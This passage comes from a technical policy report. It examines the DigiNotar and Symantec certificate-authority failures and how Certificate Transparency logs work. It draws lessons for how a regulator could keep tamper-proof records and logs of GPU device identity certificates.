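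Comodo, a much larger CA, had suffered a similar attack in March 2011. ENISA put its share of the world market at about a quarter and wrote that CAs of this size were arguably "too large to fail". But the break-in at Comodo had produced only nine false certificates, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*, and browser makers can block nine known certificates one by one. The two cases therefore differ in how much was known about the false certificates as well as in size, so they cannot show what browser makers would have done about a large CA that had lost track of what it had signed. Symantec, which browser makers eventually distrusted, was large, but no intruder had gained control of its keys.

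### The Dutch state as a relying party

The removal did the most harm to the Dutch state, DigiNotar's main customer. CIO, a trade magazine, reported that DigiNotar had issued 57,956 certificates in various Dutch sectors. The system citizens used to log in to government services relied on DigiNotar certificates, as did the vehicle registry and the tax administration. According to Gutmann, the government at first believed DigiNotar's assurance that the break-in was under control, which the state's computer emergency team had supported after a check.

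On 2 September Fox-IT's early findings showed that the intruder had also been on the server for government certificates, but there was no proof of misuse. The interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011), stated that this server's logs passed their integrity checks and showed no deletions, unlike those on the servers where the intruder had signed certificates. But there were also two serial numbers that nobody could explain. Interior minister Piet Hein Donner told parliament that 2% uncertainty had been enough for the government to treat the certificates as 100% unreliable, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Vragenuur* (2011), the record of question time. The final report supports his caution, since it found that somebody, presumably the intruder, had switched off logging on that server for eight hours on 2 July.

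The government publicly withdrew its trust in DigiNotar on the night of 2 to 3 September, and on 3 September a director acting for the state took operational control of the company under a power of attorney. But the state could not stop using DigiNotar's certificates that day. It left hundreds of government sites online, with a warning that visitors could not be sure they were on the right site. Donner explained that taking the sites down would have disrupted too much traffic (Security Management, *Geen zekerheid over veiligheid overheidssites*).

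The citizens' login system soon had new certificates from another of the state's seven suppliers. Automatic connections between computers were much harder to switch to new certificates. The vehicle registry exchanged data with the police, insurers and other organisations, and a spokesman told reporters that all of them had to change certificates at the same moment or the connections would fail.

The government wanted more time, so Microsoft delayed a Windows update in the Netherlands by one week "at the explicit request of the Dutch government" (Forstrom, 2011, *More on Microsoft's response to the DigiNotar compromise*). eWeek reported that Microsoft checked a computer's location before sending it the update. Dutch users could still install it by hand.

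The delay affected only part of Microsoft's response. On 29 August Microsoft had already removed two DigiNotar roots from its trust list. The delayed update went further and blocked every CA that DigiNotar owned or managed. Some of DigiNotar's government certificates chained up to the Dutch state's own root, so removing DigiNotar's roots had not affected them. Microsoft's *More on DigiNotar Certificates, and September Bulletins* (2011) gives the full list of blocked certificates, which includes three of DigiNotar's government intermediates. The list also includes certificates in which two other CAs, Entrust and GTE, had vouched for DigiNotar's roots, which gave DigiNotar's certificates further routes to an accepted root.

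A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September, but the state was still phasing out DigiNotar's certificates. Those for government services and legal signatures were all to end on 28 September. The Dutch government (2011) then told parliament about special measures that let the land registry, notaries and bailiffs keep exchanging data for some time after that date. On 1 November DigiNotar's managers revoked most of the remaining public certificates, but not those for the tax administration and two private CAs. The tax administration had taken extra security measures and accepted the remaining risk. Fox-IT had also encountered this dependence on DigiNotar during its investigation, when it could not shut down two systems to copy their disks because the tax and customs administration needed them.

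In November the Dutch Ministry of the Interior (2011) cautiously concluded that the consequences had been manageable. Ministers reported that Microsoft's update had caused trouble only at the online service desks of a few municipalities, according to Computable, a Dutch trade publication, though the introduction of an on-board computer for taxis was delayed by about six months. The state had judged all the certificates equally unreliable, but it retired them according to how hard they were to replace. It could do this because other suppliers could certify the same services. A GPU's owner cannot get its identity from another supplier, so a chip regulator has more reason to avoid total removal.

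### Records a chip issuer must keep out of its own reach

Good records can keep an issuer's certificates in use. Later in 2011, doubts arose about KPN, another supplier of government certificates. An outside firm found adequate records for every government service certificate that KPN had issued since 1 March, and the Dutch government concluded that KPN had issued none of them improperly. That conclusion holds only if the list of issued certificates was complete, and DigiNotar could not show that its own list was.

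For chips, the corresponding danger is that an intruder gets into the factory system that signs device identity certificates. A regulator could use four kinds of record to tell genuine certificates from false ones afterwards, provided that nobody with access to the signing system can alter those records.

| Record | Who holds it | What it settles after a break-in |
|---|---|---|
| A fingerprint of every device identity certificate | The regulator or an independent custodian, who dates each entry on receipt | Which certificates existed before the intruder arrived |
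| The public key read from each finished chip | A separate system at the factory, with a copy outside it | Whether a certificate belongs to a real chip |
| A running count of signatures by each key | A log server that receives data from the security module and cannot send any back | Whether a certificate is missing from the deposit |
| The times at which staff activated each key | A witnessed log outside the computer network | Which issuers the intruder could not have used |

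The fingerprint has to cover the whole certificate, including the chip's public key, because a list of serial numbers would not expose a fraudulent certificate that reuses an old number. The custodian has to supply the date, because an intruder can write any date into a certificate.

Suppose a factory certifies a million GPUs a year at a steady rate, and the chipmaker discovers an intruder 32 days after the first breach, as DigiNotar did. Without outside records, all million identities are in doubt. If the custodian holds dated fingerprints, about 912,000 identities are safe because the custodian received their fingerprints before the intruder arrived, and the regulator would have to examine only the other 88,000 or so.

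For those, the fingerprints alone are not enough, because an intruder who controls the signing system can send the custodian false certificates along with the genuine ones. The regulator would therefore compare each certificate with the keys read from finished chips, much as DigiNotar's daily test compared certificates with back-office records. If no chip contains a certificate's key, the certificate is false or the result of a factory error, and the regulator can refuse it. This comparison fails if the intruder can change both sets of records, so the factory should not run them under one administrator's account, which is how DigiNotar ran its CA servers.

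The signature count covers the opposite case, in which the intruder signs a certificate and keeps it from the custodian. If a key has signed 1,000,050 certificates and the custodian has received 1,000,000, 50 are missing. The log would have to count revocation lists and other signed files separately. The regulator can refuse the missing 50 without seeing them, because it accepts only certificates that match a fingerprint. The same rule works if a thief copies the issuer's private key and signs certificates where no log can count them. The chipmaker would then certify new chips with a new key, and chips already on the list would keep their identities.

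A regulator is better placed to use such a list than browser makers were in 2011. Browsers had to check each certificate with DigiNotar over a network that the attacker might control. A regulator could store the whole list, since a million fingerprints of a typical 32 bytes each would take up only 32 megabytes. Cloud customers who verify chips for their own purposes would also need a copy, or they would still have to reject every chip under the compromised issuer.

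The chipmaker's status service should likewise never return "good" for a certificate it has no record of. The regulator should also test the records before it needs them, because DigiNotar's daily comparison was broken on the day the intruder signed the first certificates. For instance, the regulator could ask the chipmaker every quarter to account for a randomly chosen day's production.

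## Detecting false certificates with public logs

After the break-in at DigiNotar, nobody could list the certificates its servers had signed. Browser makers have since closed much of this gap with Certificate Transparency (CT), a system of public logs that record web certificates as CAs issue them. The break-in motivated CT, according to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025). A CA can still sign a false certificate, but browsers are unlikely to accept it unless it has been publicly logged.

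### From submission to browser check

A log is a server that accepts certificates and adds them to a list from which its operator may never delete anything. Ayer (2025), in *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work*, describes how a certificate gets into one:

1. The CA prepares a precertificate, which has the same contents as the planned certificate but which browsers will not accept.
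2. The CA sends the precertificate to several logs.
3. Each log returns a signed certificate timestamp, a receipt with the time and the log's signature.
4. The CA puts these timestamps into the final certificate, signs it and gives it to the website.
5. When a visitor opens the site, the browser looks for enough valid timestamps from logs it recognises. If there are too few, it refuses to load the page.

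CAs need the precertificate because the final certificate must contain the receipts, and a log issues a receipt only after receiving a submission.

A signed timestamp is a promise by the log's operator to add the entry within a fixed period. Apple limits this period to 24 hours for logs of the older design and one minute for those of the newer design. If the entry never appears, anyone who holds the timestamp can prove that the operator broke the promise. Because the log supplies the time, a CA can't backdate a certificate on its own.

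Browsers reject certificates that are missing from the logs, so an intruder in a CA's systems has to log a false certificate for browsers to accept it, and its target can then find it. Website owners mostly rely on monitors, services that download every new entry and send an alert when a certificate appears for a customer's domain. Ayer's company runs one and keeps the contents of all the logs in a 51-terabyte database. Google found false Symantec certificates for its own domain in the logs in 2015.

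If browsers had required logging in 2011, the DigiNotar intruder would have had to log the Google certificate signed on 10 July. Google could have seen it by the next day, 24 days before anyone began using it on a large scale.

### Inclusion and consistency proofs

Logs arrange their entries in a Merkle tree, a structure built from hashes. This lets an outsider check that a log contains a certain certificate, and that the operator hasn't deleted or altered older entries, without downloading the whole log each time. *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) gives the exact definition. It describes a second version of CT that never came into wide use, but the tree works the same way in the logs that browsers rely on.

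Write H for the hash function, which produces 32 bytes, and ‖ for joining two pieces of data end to end. The tree has two rules:

- The hash of an entry *d* is H(0x00 ‖ *d*).
- The hash of a pair is H(0x01 ‖ left ‖ right), where left and right are the two hashes below it.

The different first bytes prevent anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry. The log applies the second rule level by level until a single top hash remains. Changing any entry would change the top hash. The operator signs the top hash together with the number of entries to produce a signed tree head.

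For example, a log might have eight entries with hashes h1 to h8. Someone who holds the third certificate wants to check that it is in the log.

| Step | The log supplies | The verifier computes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | h3, from the certificate |
| 2 | h4 | h34, from h3 and h4 |
| 3 | h12 | h1234, from h12 and h34 |
| 4 | h5678 | the top hash, from h1234 and h5678 |

If the result equals the signed top hash, the certificate is in the log. The three hashes the log supplied are the inclusion proof. To fake a proof for a certificate that isn't in the log, the operator would have to find different data with the same hash, which nobody can feasibly do.

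Each additional hash doubles the number of log entries that a proof can cover, so 30 hashes are enough for 2³⁰ entries, or about 1.07 billion. At 32 bytes per hash, a 960-byte proof is enough to confirm that a log of that size contains a particular entry.

A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown. Suppose a monitor saved the top hash, h1234, when the log had four entries. When the log reaches eight, it supplies h5678, and the monitor hashes the two together. If the result matches the new top hash, the first four entries are still there, unchanged and in the same order. The proof needs at most ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 1 hashes for a log of *n* entries, or 31 for the log of a billion entries.

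Browsers normally check only the signatures on the timestamps, because the log may not have added a new certificate to its tree yet, so someone else has to check whether log operators keep their promises. Google runs a monitor that checks whether each log is available, whether certificates appear in time, and whether the tree stays consistent. Acer (2025) reports in *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* that Google's engineers take turns watching the results and aim to respond to problems within 24 hours.

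### CT in 2026

Chrome, Edge, Firefox and Apple's software all enforce Certificate Transparency. Under Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy*, a certificate needs timestamps from two logs if it is valid for up to 180 days, and from three if it is valid for longer. The logs must be run by at least two different operators. *Apple's Next CT Policy Update* sets the same numbers.

Firefox was the last to join, and began enforcing CT on desktop computers in February 2025 (Keeler, *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms*, 2025). Mozilla's *Firefox for Android Release Notes* (2025) announced enforcement on Android phones that November. Within weeks, a user reported in Mozilla's *CT not enforced if no SCTs is sent* that the phone version still opened a test site that sent no timestamps. Mozilla had not confirmed the fault when the bug report was new.

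For years, CAs were allowed to issue unlogged certificates to customers who wanted privacy and did not need one that worked in browsers. Since 15 June 2026, Google Chrome has required CAs to log every website precertificate in at least one recognised log before issuing the certificate. Two weeks before that date, DigiCert stopped letting customers opt out of logging. An accepted CA that issues an unlogged website certificate now breaches Chrome's policy, even if nobody tries to use the certificate in Chrome.

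The log operators include Google, Cloudflare, Let's Encrypt and several other CAs. Each runs several logs, because a log typically accepts only certificates that expire within a particular six-month period. Once all those certificates have expired, the operator can shut the log down, so the number of logs keeps changing.

Operators are also moving to a newer design called Static CT, which is cheaper because monitors can fetch much of the data from caches. Feisty Duck's security newsletter reported the designer's estimate that the first such log costs about $10,000 a year to run. By December 2025 almost half of the logs for certificates expiring in early 2027 used this design. Aas (2025), in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, explained that Let's Encrypt, a large non-profit CA, planned to shut down its older logs by the end of February 2026. Google was more cautious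 and at first required at least one timestamp from an older log, in case the new software failed. DeBlasio (2025), in *Discussion*, proposed dropping that rule in November 2025, when three operators had newer logs that Chrome recognised.

Many CAs made mistakes during the changeover. In December 2025, Ayer found 16 that had issued certificates that some or all major browsers would reject. Most had used logs that Google or Apple did not yet fully recognise. One, Cybertrust Japan, had left out a field when copying timestamps, which made the logs' signatures invalid.

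Google wants to merge logging with issuance. *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) describes its plan for Merkle Tree Certificates. A CA puts its certificates in a public tree and signs the tree head, and each website receives a short inclusion proof in place of a chain of signatures. A CA can't issue such a certificate without putting it in the tree. Google's main motive is to keep certificates small, because signatures that resist quantum computers are large. It is testing the scheme with Cloudflare, plans a first public stage in early 2027 and hopes to open it to more CAs in the third quarter.

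### Twelve certificates that nobody noticed

A public log helps expose false certificates only if someone checks it. Cloudflare runs 1.1.1.1, a service that translates website names into network addresses for millions of devices. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian CA, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. Anyone who held the matching private keys and could intercept a user's traffic might have impersonated the service to software that accepted Fina's certificates.

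All twelve certificates were in public logs, but the first public report came on 1 September 2025, in a post on the forum Hacker News, more than 18 months after the first certificate was issued. Cloudflare then misjudged two reports sent to its vulnerability programme and began to respond only after a third message, on a public mailing list. Three of the certificates had still not been revoked. Cloudflare runs logs and offers a monitoring service, and it conceded that it should have caught the problem earlier.

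Fina said it had issued the certificates for internal tests and destroyed the keys, but Cloudflare could not verify this. There is no evidence that anyone misused the certificates. Still, the discovery depended partly on luck, because Fina could have kept them out of the logs. Chrome, Apple and Mozilla did not accept Fina's root, though Microsoft did. Most software that looks up network addresses does not require proof of logging, so unlogged certificates would have worked just as well with that software.

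A monitor finds a false certificate only after the CA has issued it. A log operator can also cheat by showing one version of the tree to monitors and another to a victim, each with valid proofs. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol alone cannot rule this out, so users have to trust each log to some extent. Monitors can detect this kind of cheating if they compare the tree heads they receive. Browser makers reduce the risk by requiring timestamps from two log operators, who would have to collude to deceive a user. Google's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* requires logs to be consistent "from every point of view" and lets Google remove a log at any time.

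Chrome also stops enforcing its logging requirement on a computer that hasn't received a new list of logs for 70 days. Google accepts this so that outdated browsers don't reject good certificates recorded in logs missing from their lists. A regulator has far fewer verifiers to keep up to date, and could make them stop accepting chips when their list of logs is too old.

### Who would watch a log of chip identities

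Laurie and colleagues point out that the same mechanism can record any kind of data. In a log for chips, each entry would be a device identity certificate. The regulator would accept a chip's attestation only if the chip's certificate was in the log. The chip would not need to store proof that its certificate had been logged, because the regulator could look it up. A chipmaker that made a logging mistake, as the 16 CAs did, could correct it without touching any hardware.

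A dated list of fingerprints kept by a custodian would have narrowed the damage at DigiNotar, and it already offers some of this protection. But everyone who uses that list has to trust the custodian. A log adds proofs that others, such as a cloud customer or a foreign regulator, can check for themselves. If a government ordered the custodian to slip 100 false identities into the list, a foreign regulator with its own copy of the log would at least see 100 new entries.

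Readers of a public log of chip certificates would struggle to tell which entries were false. On the web, a bank knows which certificates it has requested, so a single unfamiliar entry is enough to alert it. For chips, only the chipmaker knows which certificates should exist, and the log is supposed to check the chipmaker's work. A data-centre owner can confirm that each of its own GPUs is in the log, but cannot tell whether another entry belongs to someone else's GPU or to a key stored on a laptop. To find false entries, several parties would have to compare the log with their own records.

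| Who compares | What they know | What the comparison could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The foundry and the packaging firm | How many chips passed the final test | More identities than chips |
| Server makers and distributors | Which chips they received | An identity in use whose chip was never delivered |
| Export authorities | How many chips the exporter declared, and for which country | Identities registered abroad without a matching export |
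| Data-centre owners | Which chips they installed | An identity that somebody else has also registered |

The regulator would have to bring these records together, since no other party has all of them. It would also need a way to check them, because the packaging firm may depend on the chipmaker for much of its business, and customs declarations may list servers or boards without identifying the chips inside.

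A log can contain false certificates even when its total matches the number of chips made. Suppose a factory makes 10,000 GPUs and an employee helps a smuggler take 2,000 of them before they receive certificates. The employee then gets the factory to certify 2,000 keys stored on an ordinary server. The log has 10,000 entries and the packaging firm reports 10,000 chips, so the totals agree. A data centre can register 10,000 GPUs while holding only 8,000, because the server uses its keys to pass attestation checks for the missing 2,000. The smuggled chips can still do AI work wherever nobody asks for attestation.

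The regulator could expose this by comparing the log with a list of keys from the packaging firm. If the firm reads the public key from every chip during the final test, its list will contain 2,000 keys that are not in the log, and the log will contain 2,000 that the firm never read. The employee would then need an accomplice at the packaging firm, which is a good reason to have the two companies collect their records separately.

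### What the log would and would not expose

A log would help most against false or surplus identities, and much less once a genuine chip or its firmware has been compromised.

| Failure | Would a log of identities expose it? |
|---|---|
| A thief steals a factory's signing key and certifies keys on a laptop | Yes, as surplus entries, if the thief logs them. If not, the regulator refuses them |
| The chipmaker certifies a key that is in no chip | Yes, unless an uncertified chip makes the totals match and nobody compares keys |
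| A chip has two identities | Yes, as a surplus |
| Two certificates share a serial number or a public key | Yes, from the entries alone |
| Somebody copies the private key out of a genuine chip | No |
| The chipmaker approves faulty firmware | No |
| The chipmaker delays revoking a leaked identity | Only if the log also records revocations, and somebody knows when the chipmaker learned of the leak |

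Surplus entries would usually take longer to find than a false certificate on the web, which a bank's monitor can report within a day. A factory that certifies a million GPUs a year adds about 2,740 entries a day. Five added by a thief would look ordinary among them until the regulator compared the records. If the regulator did this every three months, a false identity could go undetected for that long.

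A public log would not reveal a copied key, because the key's certificate is genuine and the chipmaker issued it only once. Detecting the copy would require evidence of how the key is used, such as two machines in different places answering with the same identity.

A certificate log would not reveal faulty firmware either, since the identity certificate does not depend on which version the chip runs. A second log, for reference values, would solve part of this problem. NVIDIA already signs its reference values, but a valid signature doesn't reveal what else NVIDIA has signed. If a regulator accepted only logged values, a chipmaker could not secretly approve a special firmware version for one customer. Experts would still have to examine the code to find a flaw in a version that everyone uses.

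Logging must not hold up the production line. Apple requires web certificate logs to be available 99% of the time, which allows more than three and a half days of downtime a year. A chipmaker could follow the model of Merkle Tree Certificates and put each day's identities in one tree, sign it overnight and submit it before the chips leave the factory. For 2,740 chips, each inclusion proof would take 12 hashes, or 384 bytes. The regulator would have to compare tree heads with other parties to check that the chipmaker hadn't signed two different trees for the same day.

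### Hiding production volumes and customers

Chipmakers would probably object most strongly to exposing commercial secrets. Competitors and investors could use a public log of full certificates to count how many GPUs of each model a factory finished every day, well before the chipmaker reported its sales. Outsiders could sometimes work out who bought the GPUs, even if the certificates didn't name the buyer. Someone who rents GPUs from a cloud company can request their certificates, find them in the log and see when the factory made the GPUs. With enough samples, the renter could estimate which batches the cloud company bought. A foreign intelligence service might do the same for a government data centre.

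Logging web certificates raised a milder version of this problem, because certificates can reveal the names of internal systems or unannounced products. Google chose disclosure when it made logging compulsory. That precedent is weak for chips, since website owners usually want the public to know their addresses, while no chipmaker wants to publish its output.

To hide the contents of certificates, a log could store only a hash of each one. This would work better for chips than for websites. If a web log held hashes of domain names, outsiders could hash likely names and look for matches. A chip's certificate contains a long, random public key that nobody can guess, so only someone who already has the certificate can find its entry.

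Hashing has two drawbacks. First, it leaves the number of entries visible, which is the figure the chipmaker most wants to hide. The chipmaker could add dummy entries to disguise it, but then nobody could compare the number of entries with the number of chips. Second, monitors could no longer see that two certificates contain the same public key, because the certificates would have different hashes. Storing a separate hash of the key in the log would fix this. A separate hash of the serial number would be riskier if the numbers follow a pattern, since outsiders could recover them by trying every value.

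The other answer is to restrict access. Regulators and approved auditors would read the full log, each owner could look up its own chips, and everyone else would see only the top hashes. These reveal nothing about the entries, but anyone could use them to check that regulators in two countries hold the same log. Proofs would still reveal a little about the log's size, since a proof with 20 hashes implies more than 524,288 entries. The chipmaker could avoid this by starting a new tree for each small batch.

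Restricting access to a log means that fewer people can check it for errors. Outsiders found the false certificates for 1.1.1.1 after Cloudflare, which runs its own monitoring service, had missed them for a year and a half. With a closed log, the regulator's staff would have to find such errors themselves, and a regulator under political pressure could ignore them. Releasing the full entries after two or three years would restore some outside scrutiny, and by then the production figures should have lost much of their commercial value.

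For chips, restricting access to the log while publishing its top hashes looks like the better compromise. Most outsiders lack the factory and shipping records needed to judge an unfamiliar entry. Hashing the entries instead would hide the details from the parties who need them to find duplicates, unless the chipmaker also gave those parties the certificates.

### Logs that device makers already run

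Some technology companies already keep public logs of the software on their devices. Google logs the official system images for its Pixel phones, so that owners can check whether their phones run software that Google released to everybody. Apple logs the software on its Private Cloud Compute servers, which handle some AI requests from its devices, and a user's device sends data only to a server that attests to running a logged version. Apple's requirement is close to the browser rule for certificates, and it shows that attestation and logging can work together in a product with many users.

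Both logs cover software that is identical across many machines. A log of chip identities would have a separate entry for each machine, which would make it more commercially sensitive but not technically difficult. A million certificates of two kilobytes each would take up two gigabytes, a tiny fraction of the size of the web's logs.

No large maker of AI chips appears to publish such a log. The front page of NVIDIA's device-identity site doesn't mention a list of issued device certificates. Intel and AMD run services that supply the certificate for a particular processor on request. These help someone who already has the processor, but an outsider can't use them to count the other processors.

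Chips sold before the log existed would need a separate check. A chipmaker could upload all its old certificates on the first day, but the log could prove only that they existed by then, so any false ones would enter along with the rest. On the web, this problem went away as old certificates expired. Chip certificates may never expire, so the regulator would have to ask owners to register the chips they hold and then investigate the old identities that nobody claims.

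## Removing an issuer that much of the web depends on: Symantec, 2015–2018

In September 2015 Google found that Symantec, an American security company, had signed a certificate for one of Google's domains without Google's request. Symantec had bought several of the oldest CAs, including VeriSign, Thawte and GeoTrust, and still sold certificates under their names. At the start of 2015, these brands together had signed more than 30% of the web's valid certificates. Browser makers took three years to remove Symantec, and by then another company had taken over its customers.

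### Test certificates and an order to log

Symantec's staff had issued the certificate as a test. The company first admitted to 23 such certificates, for domains belonging to five organisations, including Google and the browser maker Opera. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) reports that Google then found more in the public logs within minutes. After another internal check, Symantec reported 164 more certificates for 76 domains, and 2,458 for unregistered domains.

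The practice went back to 2009. Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues* reports Symantec's explanation that testers could use an old tool to request certificates that nobody reviewed, and that the staff who were supposed to check applications did not always check those sent by colleagues. Symantec dismissed three employees. It maintained that the tool had never exposed private keys to its employees, and Google told it to have an outside auditor verify this. Mozilla later wrote that Symantec's staff would have had access to the keys. If so, any of them who could also intercept traffic might have impersonated the sites named in the certificates.

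Sleevi also announced that from 1 June 2016, Symantec had to put every certificate it issued into the public logs, or Chrome might show users a warning. Until then, Google had required logging only for extended-validation (EV) certificates, for which the CA checks the legal identity of the company behind a site. Symantec could still issue certificates as before, but outsiders could see what it issued from then on, which became important when the next scandal broke.

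### Four partners with little supervision

On 19 January 2017, a post on Mozilla's public forum reported more questionable Symantec certificates. CrossCert, Symantec's South Korean partner, received most of the blame. Symantec let CrossCert and three other companies, Certisign, CertSuperior and Certisur, check applicants and have certificates issued from Symantec's systems. The certificates did not show which partner had approved them.

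CrossCert's staff had approved certificates for domains that neither company controlled. They had also approved certificates with "test" or a number in place of the owner's name or location. Symantec's software flagged some of these requests, but CrossCert's staff could override the flags, and Symantec had no process for reviewing the overrides.

Symantec relied on the partners' yearly audits to supervise them, and it missed or tolerated other warnings besides CrossCert's incomplete audit. CertSuperior's auditor found poorly trained staff, an insecure network and unauthorised people with access to issuance, and before 2016 CertSuperior had used an auditor without a WebTrust licence. Certisur had never had an audit against the Baseline Requirements. Three of the four partners had also issued EV certificates without the required audits. Symantec discovered this before 2017 but did not report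 the certificates to Mozilla as false, and apparently did not block the partners from issuing more.

Mozilla also describes how Symantec dealt with UniCredit, a bank that ran its own issuing CA under a Symantec root. The bank repeatedly broke the rules on what a certificate must contain and could not produce a proper audit. Symantec told the bank to stop issuing certificates, but planned to wait until the end of November 2016 to revoke its CA so that the bank could move its services elsewhere. In October the bank issued another certificate, and Symantec revoked the CA that month. Symantec explained that it had wanted to minimise disruption for a customer, a concern that browser makers had to weigh for Symantec's own customers a few months later.

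Mozilla listed 17 issues, struck out two after reading Symantec's replies, and called some of the others minor. It thought Symantec had reacted swiftly to the CrossCert discovery, because the company soon decided to end the whole partner programme. But it concluded that only luck had prevented similar failures at the other partners.

### 127 certificates or 30,000

In March 2017, Google's engineers announced that an initial set of 127 certificates had grown to at least 30,000, issued over several years. Google accused Symantec of giving at least four parties the means to have certificates issued without supervising them, and of disclosing problems only when asked about them specifically. Full disclosure had taken more than a month.

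Symantec called the claims "exaggerated and misleading" and insisted that the correct figure was 127. It told customers that these certificates had not harmed consumers, as Tom's Hardware's *Symantec Responds To Google Distrusting Its Certificates* reported.

The two companies were counting different things. The 127 were certificates that investigators had confirmed as false. The larger figure roughly matches all the certificates still in use that rested on the four partners' checks. In April 2017 Symantec gave Mozilla the number for each partner and the results of its review so far:

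| Partner | Certificates in use | Reviewed | With errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrossCert | 10,603 | 8,459 | 200 |
| CertSuperior | 4,430 | 4,316 | 228 |
| Certisign | 13,521 | 8,685 | 34 |
| Certisur | 2,935 | 1,550 | 12 |
| Total | 31,489 | 23,010 | 474 |

About 2% of the reviewed certificates had errors, including misspelled company names, an outdated name for Mexico City, and cases where the partner could not document the owner's details. Symantec said it revoked such certificates within 24 hours. So Symantec's partners did not issue 30,000 certificates to impostors, and Google did not claim they had. But the review was weaker for partners other than CrossCert, because Symantec looked for errors in those partners' own records, which Mozilla considered suspect after reading the partners' audits.

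Google's broader count also has a basis in the Baseline Requirements, which require a CA to check applicants in a prescribed way. A certificate issued without that check breaches the requirements even if everything in it is true.

### Why browser makers did not remove Symantec at once

Browser makers could remove DigiNotar within days in 2011 because only about 700 public web certificates depended on it. But in December 2017, nine months after Google's announcement about Symantec, Rapid7 (2017), a security company that scans the internet, still found more than seven million valid Symantec certificates. About 4.5 million listed Symantec as their issuer, 2 million listed GeoTrust and 770,000 listed RapidSSL.

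Google cited two measures of how much the web depended on Symantec. Symantec's CAs had signed more than 30% of valid certificates in January 2015, though their share had fallen since, and 42% of certificate checks in Firefox involved a Symantec certificate. Google warned that the 42% figure greatly overstated the likely damage. The figure was based on visits, so busy sites dominated it. Many of those sites either replaced their certificates automatically or used short-lived ones that the planned restrictions would not affect.

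Old devices made the problem worse because some accepted few roots other than Symantec's, which manufacturers had been building into products since the early days of web certificates. A company whose website also had to serve such devices might have been unable to move to another CA, however much time it had.

Google was also concerned that if sudden removal caused thousands of ordinary sites to produce warnings on the same day, people would learn to click past them. And if only one browser showed the warnings, its users would tend to blame the browser.

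Waiting was also less dangerous than it had been with DigiNotar. No intruder had controlled Symantec's keys, and Google's announcement named no victim of a false Symantec certificate. The lack of a named victim is weak evidence that no attack took place, since most of Symantec's certificates did not have to appear in any log before June 2016. But while browser makers discussed dates, they had no sign that anyone was using false certificates against the public.

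### Two plans for phasing Symantec out

Google's first plan would have left Symantec in business as a CA under tighter limits. The maximum age at which Chrome accepted Symantec certificates would have fallen from 33 months in Chrome 59, due in June 2017, to 9 months in Chrome 64, due in early 2018. New certificates could have lasted at most nine months, to limit how long a new mistake could expose Chrome's users. For at least a year, Chrome would also have stopped showing the EV mark, the company name in the address bar, for Symantec's customers.

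Website owners complained that they could not work out when their certificates would stop working. The proposal was ambiguous because the limit covered a certificate's full period of validity in the announcement, but was measured from the date of issuance in the technical document behind it. Under the announcement, a two-year certificate issued on 1 December 2016 would have stopped working in Chrome 61 in September 2017, because its 24 months exceeded that release's limit of 21. Under the technical document, it would have worked until Chrome 64 came out in late January 2018.

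Google's final plan of 27 July 2017 used fixed dates instead. Markham (2017) passed the plan on to Mozilla's forum in *Final Decision by Google on Symantec*.

| | First plan, March 2017 | Final plan, July 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| New certificates | Symantec issues them, for nine months at most | An independent operator issues them from 1 December 2017 |
| Existing certificates | Chrome refuses them by age, in steps over six releases | Chrome 66 refuses those from before June 2016, and Chrome 70 refuses the rest |
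| EV mark | Chrome removes it at once | No penalty |
| Last step | Early 2018 | October 2018 |

The final plan gave website owners later deadlines and let them look up which one applied to them. It was stricter with Symantec, which could no longer issue certificates that Chrome accepted until it had built new systems and regained browser makers' confidence.

Most of the argument in the summer of 2017 was about when the first cut-off should fall. Google had earlier suggested August 2017, and Mozilla had suggested 1 December. Google settled on 17 April 2018, the planned release date of Chrome 66. It rejected Chrome 62, due in October 2017, because site owners would have too little notice. It rejected the next three releases because each conflicted in some way with the weeks around the new year, when many companies allow no changes to their systems.

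In the discussion that Markham opened, Alex Gaynor argued that companies with a freeze in December could replace their certificates earlier, and that CAs should not gain from dragging out the process. J.C. Jones replied that Firefox would achieve little by moving first, because Chrome's much larger number of users would be exposed until April regardless, and Mozilla would spend five months explaining why certain sites worked in Chrome and not in Firefox. Vincent Lynch, who worked for a company that sold Symantec certificates, also thought a single date would be simpler to communicate. Mozilla set its own first cut-off for Firefox 60 in May 2018.

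### Why the line fell at June 2016

Both browsers treated certificates issued before 1 June 2016 as the most dangerous because, according to Markham, Symantec's duty to log everything began on that date. For most earlier certificates, outsiders could rely only on Symantec's account of how many there were and what they contained.

The cut-off also closed a loophole. A browser cannot verify the start date that an issuer writes into a certificate, so someone with access to Symantec's systems could have avoided the logging rule by backdating a certificate to May 2016. Once Chrome refused Symantec certificates with a start date before June, this no longer worked, and any certificate with a later date had to appear in the logs.

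The mild sanction of 2015, the logging order, therefore made it possible to apply the severe one to older certificates first. Without the order, browser makers would have had no obvious reason to trust a Symantec certificate from 2017 more than one from 2014, and would have had to refuse both at once or choose an arbitrary date. In December 2017, Rapid7 counted nearly 525,000 certificates that faced the first cut-off, about 7% of the valid ones it attributed to Symantec's three largest names. The owners of the others had until October 2018 to replace them.

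A chip regulator could prepare in the same way. If a chipmaker has a first, modest failure, such as forgetting to revoke a batch of test identities, the regulator could require it to log every new device identity from a given day. If a worse failure followed, the regulator would know which identities outsiders had been able to inspect. Unlike browser makers, it could not demand replacements for the older identities, but it would know to send inspectors to those chips first.

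### Handing issuance to an independent operator

The most unusual part of the final plan was what Google called the Managed Partner Infrastructure. Another CA, with its own staff, systems and audits, would check Symantec's customers and issue their certificates. Symantec could keep selling certificates while it rebuilt its own systems.

Old devices, however, might not have the operator's root installed. Cross-signing addressed this by having an old root sign a certificate for the new issuer. A device that has only the old root can then follow the chain up to it, while a current browser can accept the same website certificate through the new issuer. In Mozilla's discussion of the plan, DigiCert, the CA that took on the job, proposed a new root cross-signed by the four Symantec roots that customers needed most. Cross-signing kept the Symantec keys that old devices trusted in use, while taking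 the day-to-day checking away from Symantec's staff.

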